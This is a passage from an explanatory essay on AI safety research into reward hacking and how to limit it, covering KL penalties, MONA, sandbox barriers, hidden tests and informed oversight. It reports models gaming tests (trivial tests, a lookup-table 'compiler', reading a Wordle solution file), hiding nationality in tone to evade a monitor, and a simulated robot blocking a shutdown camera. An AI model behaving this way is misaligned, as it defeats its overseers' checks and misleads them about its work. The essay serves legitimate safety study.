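Chatbot developers already penalise drift from the starting model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is than the starting model to produce each output. The penalty therefore limits the average change, while a quantilizer limits the largest change.

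Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail when extreme errors in the reward are common enough. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of one million, and the starting model uses it once in a billion responses. A trained model that uses it once in 10,000 responses earns about 100 more on average, but its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.001. Its other 9,999 responses are no better than before. A quantilizer with q = 1% could use the exploit at most once in 10 million responses.

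A cap on the reward would prevent this. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that one open reward model would score extremely highly, and found none that would cause this problem. A chatbot that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. They also prove that a KL penalty allows large gains in true value if extreme errors are rare and errors are independent of true value, though they doubt that real errors are independent.

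The starting model is another weak point, because it only predicts what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping an advanced agent close to such a predictor can't reliably control the agent, even if the people being predicted are trustworthy. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor has to allow for many possible responses, including some that a trustworthy person would never choose. Today's systems are too weak to show this exact failure, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the theory matters in practice.

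### Planning one step at a time

A system will learn to block a camera now for more reward later only if training credits the blocking with the later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this because it trains each action on the sum of present and future rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, the evaluator's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still carry out long plans, but training favours only steps that look useful to the evaluator in advance.

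Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward if the tests were correct and if the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that did little more than pass them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a set of good tests it hadn't seen.

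In the second setting, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject each one based only on the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

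The third setting resembles the vault. A simulated robot earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera is supposed to end the task after the first. A robot that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes. With MONA, it pushes in one box and stops. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the robot had to plan further ahead to do its job, but they could still find a planning horizon at which it did the job and did not block the camera.

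MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. For example, the programming model could have written the expected test answers into its program, and any system can try to mislead whoever gives the approval. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough to judge accurately, which gets harder as systems can do more in a single step.

MONA can also reduce performance. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that experts first took for a blunder. An evaluator would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, because better monitoring could still catch most problems.

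The approval score must not depend on what happens next. When the researchers instead based approval on the loan decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals came back. This complicates the case for delayed feedback, as used in the *RLHS* experiments, because feedback based on outcomes also rewards any trick that makes the outcome look good.

### Limiting what the system can reach

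*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested whether models cheat less when cheating takes more effort. The models played the word game Wordle on a computer that also held the solution in a file. At the easiest of six levels the file was in plain view, and at the hardest it was encrypted and hidden among many folders. Cheating fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Two of the five models cheated in every run at the easiest level and never at any other level. Barriers like these clearly reduce cheating, but a barrier that stops today's models may not stop later ones.

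*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a barrier meant to work however capable the agent becomes. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator, who reads its text and types in rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent cares only about rewards within the current episode. Power over the outside world is useless to it because its rewards are fixed before it can affect anything outside.

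The agent also has to believe this. It might instead suppose that its reward is whatever number the computer ends up storing, and try to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the number. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. They assume that keeping track of the outside world takes extra memory. They prove that, if this is true and the preference is strong enough, the agent will probably come to plan as if nothing it causes outside could affect its current rewards. Their algorithm is far too demanding to run on a real computer, so it serves only as a theoretical model.

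The sealed room prevents the agent from seizing power, but it doesn't improve the feedback, because the agent earns reward for any answer that convinces the operator. If the operator asks for a way to reverse ocean acidification, the agent might propose a catalyst that uses up oxygen, and the operator might take that proposal out of the room. Cohen and colleagues think operators can learn from wrong answers and ask the agent to criticise its own proposals. That works for mistakes people can discover safely, but not for the catalyst, whose side effects appear only after people use it. A sealed room also rules out much of what people now want from AI agents, such as installing software on their computers.

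### Limiting what the system knows about its feedback

Faking is riskier for a system that doesn't know what the evaluator will check. In the vault, guarding honestly was better than using the picture when the picture fooled the camera only 80% of the time.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and tests that the agents could run. These visible tests checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests checked combinations of features that the specification also required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table, which it could do only because it knew the tests' inputs.

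Hidden tests are therefore useful for checking a system, but training on their results gradually reveals information about them. The simulated hand from 2017 found its viewers' blind spot even though it learned about the viewers only through their choices.

Training can also make a system pay more attention to its grader, as Højmark and colleagues found in two models that had learned to cheat. They suggest that developers could measure this effect during training as an early warning of cheating.

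A system that knows nothing about its graders will often know less about how to do the job, because what graders reward usually overlaps with what people want.

### Evaluators who are cleverer but know less

Developers could also train only systems that are less capable than their evaluators. The evaluator would then misunderstand less, but might still lack the facts. *Informed oversight*, by the LessWrong contributor jessicat, gives two puzzles about this.

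In one example, an agent solves a Sudoku and submits only part of its solution. The evaluator wants to know whether the submitted numbers fit a complete solution. Even a cleverer evaluator may not be able to tell, because the solutions it finds may not match those numbers. In the other, an agent produces pictures of cats, and the evaluator wants them to be free of secret messages. If the messages are hidden well enough, the evaluator has to give every picture the same score.

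A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that the Sudoku agent can prove its answer is good by showing the complete solution, so the evaluator can reward it for doing so. The cat agent, by contrast, could prove that a picture contains a message, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. Unseen harm is usually more like the second case, because a system could easily prove that it had hurt a guard but not that it had hurt nobody.

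Getting help from better-informed people doesn't always work either. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an evaluator who uses a prediction market to decide which loan summaries to approve. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict that the summary will lead to a high reward. The evaluator would then approve it without learning the reason for the traders' prediction.

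An evaluator who could see the agent's thoughts would have all the relevant facts, but would still need to understand those thoughts, a problem ARC has been trying to solve. Until that problem is solved, keeping systems weaker than their evaluators would remove some cases where different outcomes look the same to the evaluator. It would also make the systems much less useful, since people want AI partly for work they can't do themselves.

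### Whether more capable systems exploit more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured how agents' exploitation of faulty rewards changes as the agents become more capable. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulations: traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. With five of the rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true goal, and with four of those five the drop was sudden.

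In one traffic simulation, the faulty reward was average speed, as in the earlier example of blocked on-ramps. Small networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, and only larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so testing only small networks would have given little warning. The true reward also dropped suddenly when the faulty reward measured speed only near the merge, the case most like an evaluator with a partial view. Finer control over the car's acceleration lowered the true reward too. But in the Atari game, larger networks scored higher on both the faulty and true rewards.

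Newer results from language models are mixed. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller gap between scores on visible and hidden tests for stronger models, though it never disappeared. However, a weak model might fail the hidden tests simply because it can't build a program whose parts work together. The gap also grew with task size. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Giving agents more attempts to improve their work didn't reliably close the gap.

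In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used the available exploits, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used them 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that the training increased exploit use. But the survey warns against drawing conclusions about model size from these figures, because the models also differ in many other ways.

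A more capable system is better at both cheating and doing the work honestly, so it may have less to gain from cheating. The incentive to cheat may be strongest on tasks slightly too hard for the system. This would explain why gaps grow with the size of the program and why some models start to cheat when their honest progress stalls. But *Countdown-Code* found less cheating on harder programming problems, perhaps because cheating was harder there too. If this explanation is broadly right, greater capability won't end cheating, because developers will give more capable systems harder tasks.

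### How long limits last

Some of these limits depend on what a system can't yet do, such as decrypting a file or working out what its grader checks. The evaluation group METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It has found, using mostly software tasks, that the length of task AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate doubles in a matter of months. If a developer's best system can manage 30-hour tasks and this length doubles every four months, it will reach 240 hours in a year. A barrier that would take a skilled person 240 hours to get around might therefore last only about a year.

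Other limits are part of a system's design. A quantilizer's 1/q bound doesn't weaken as the system becomes more capable, as long as the base distribution stays the same. MONA's short horizon doesn't lengthen by itself either. But developers can remove such limits, and they have more reason to as the performance they give up becomes more valuable.

Developers could agree to keep limits in place, but they would need a way to measure capability. They might use perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity could therefore lead developers to optimise harder against the same partial feedback.
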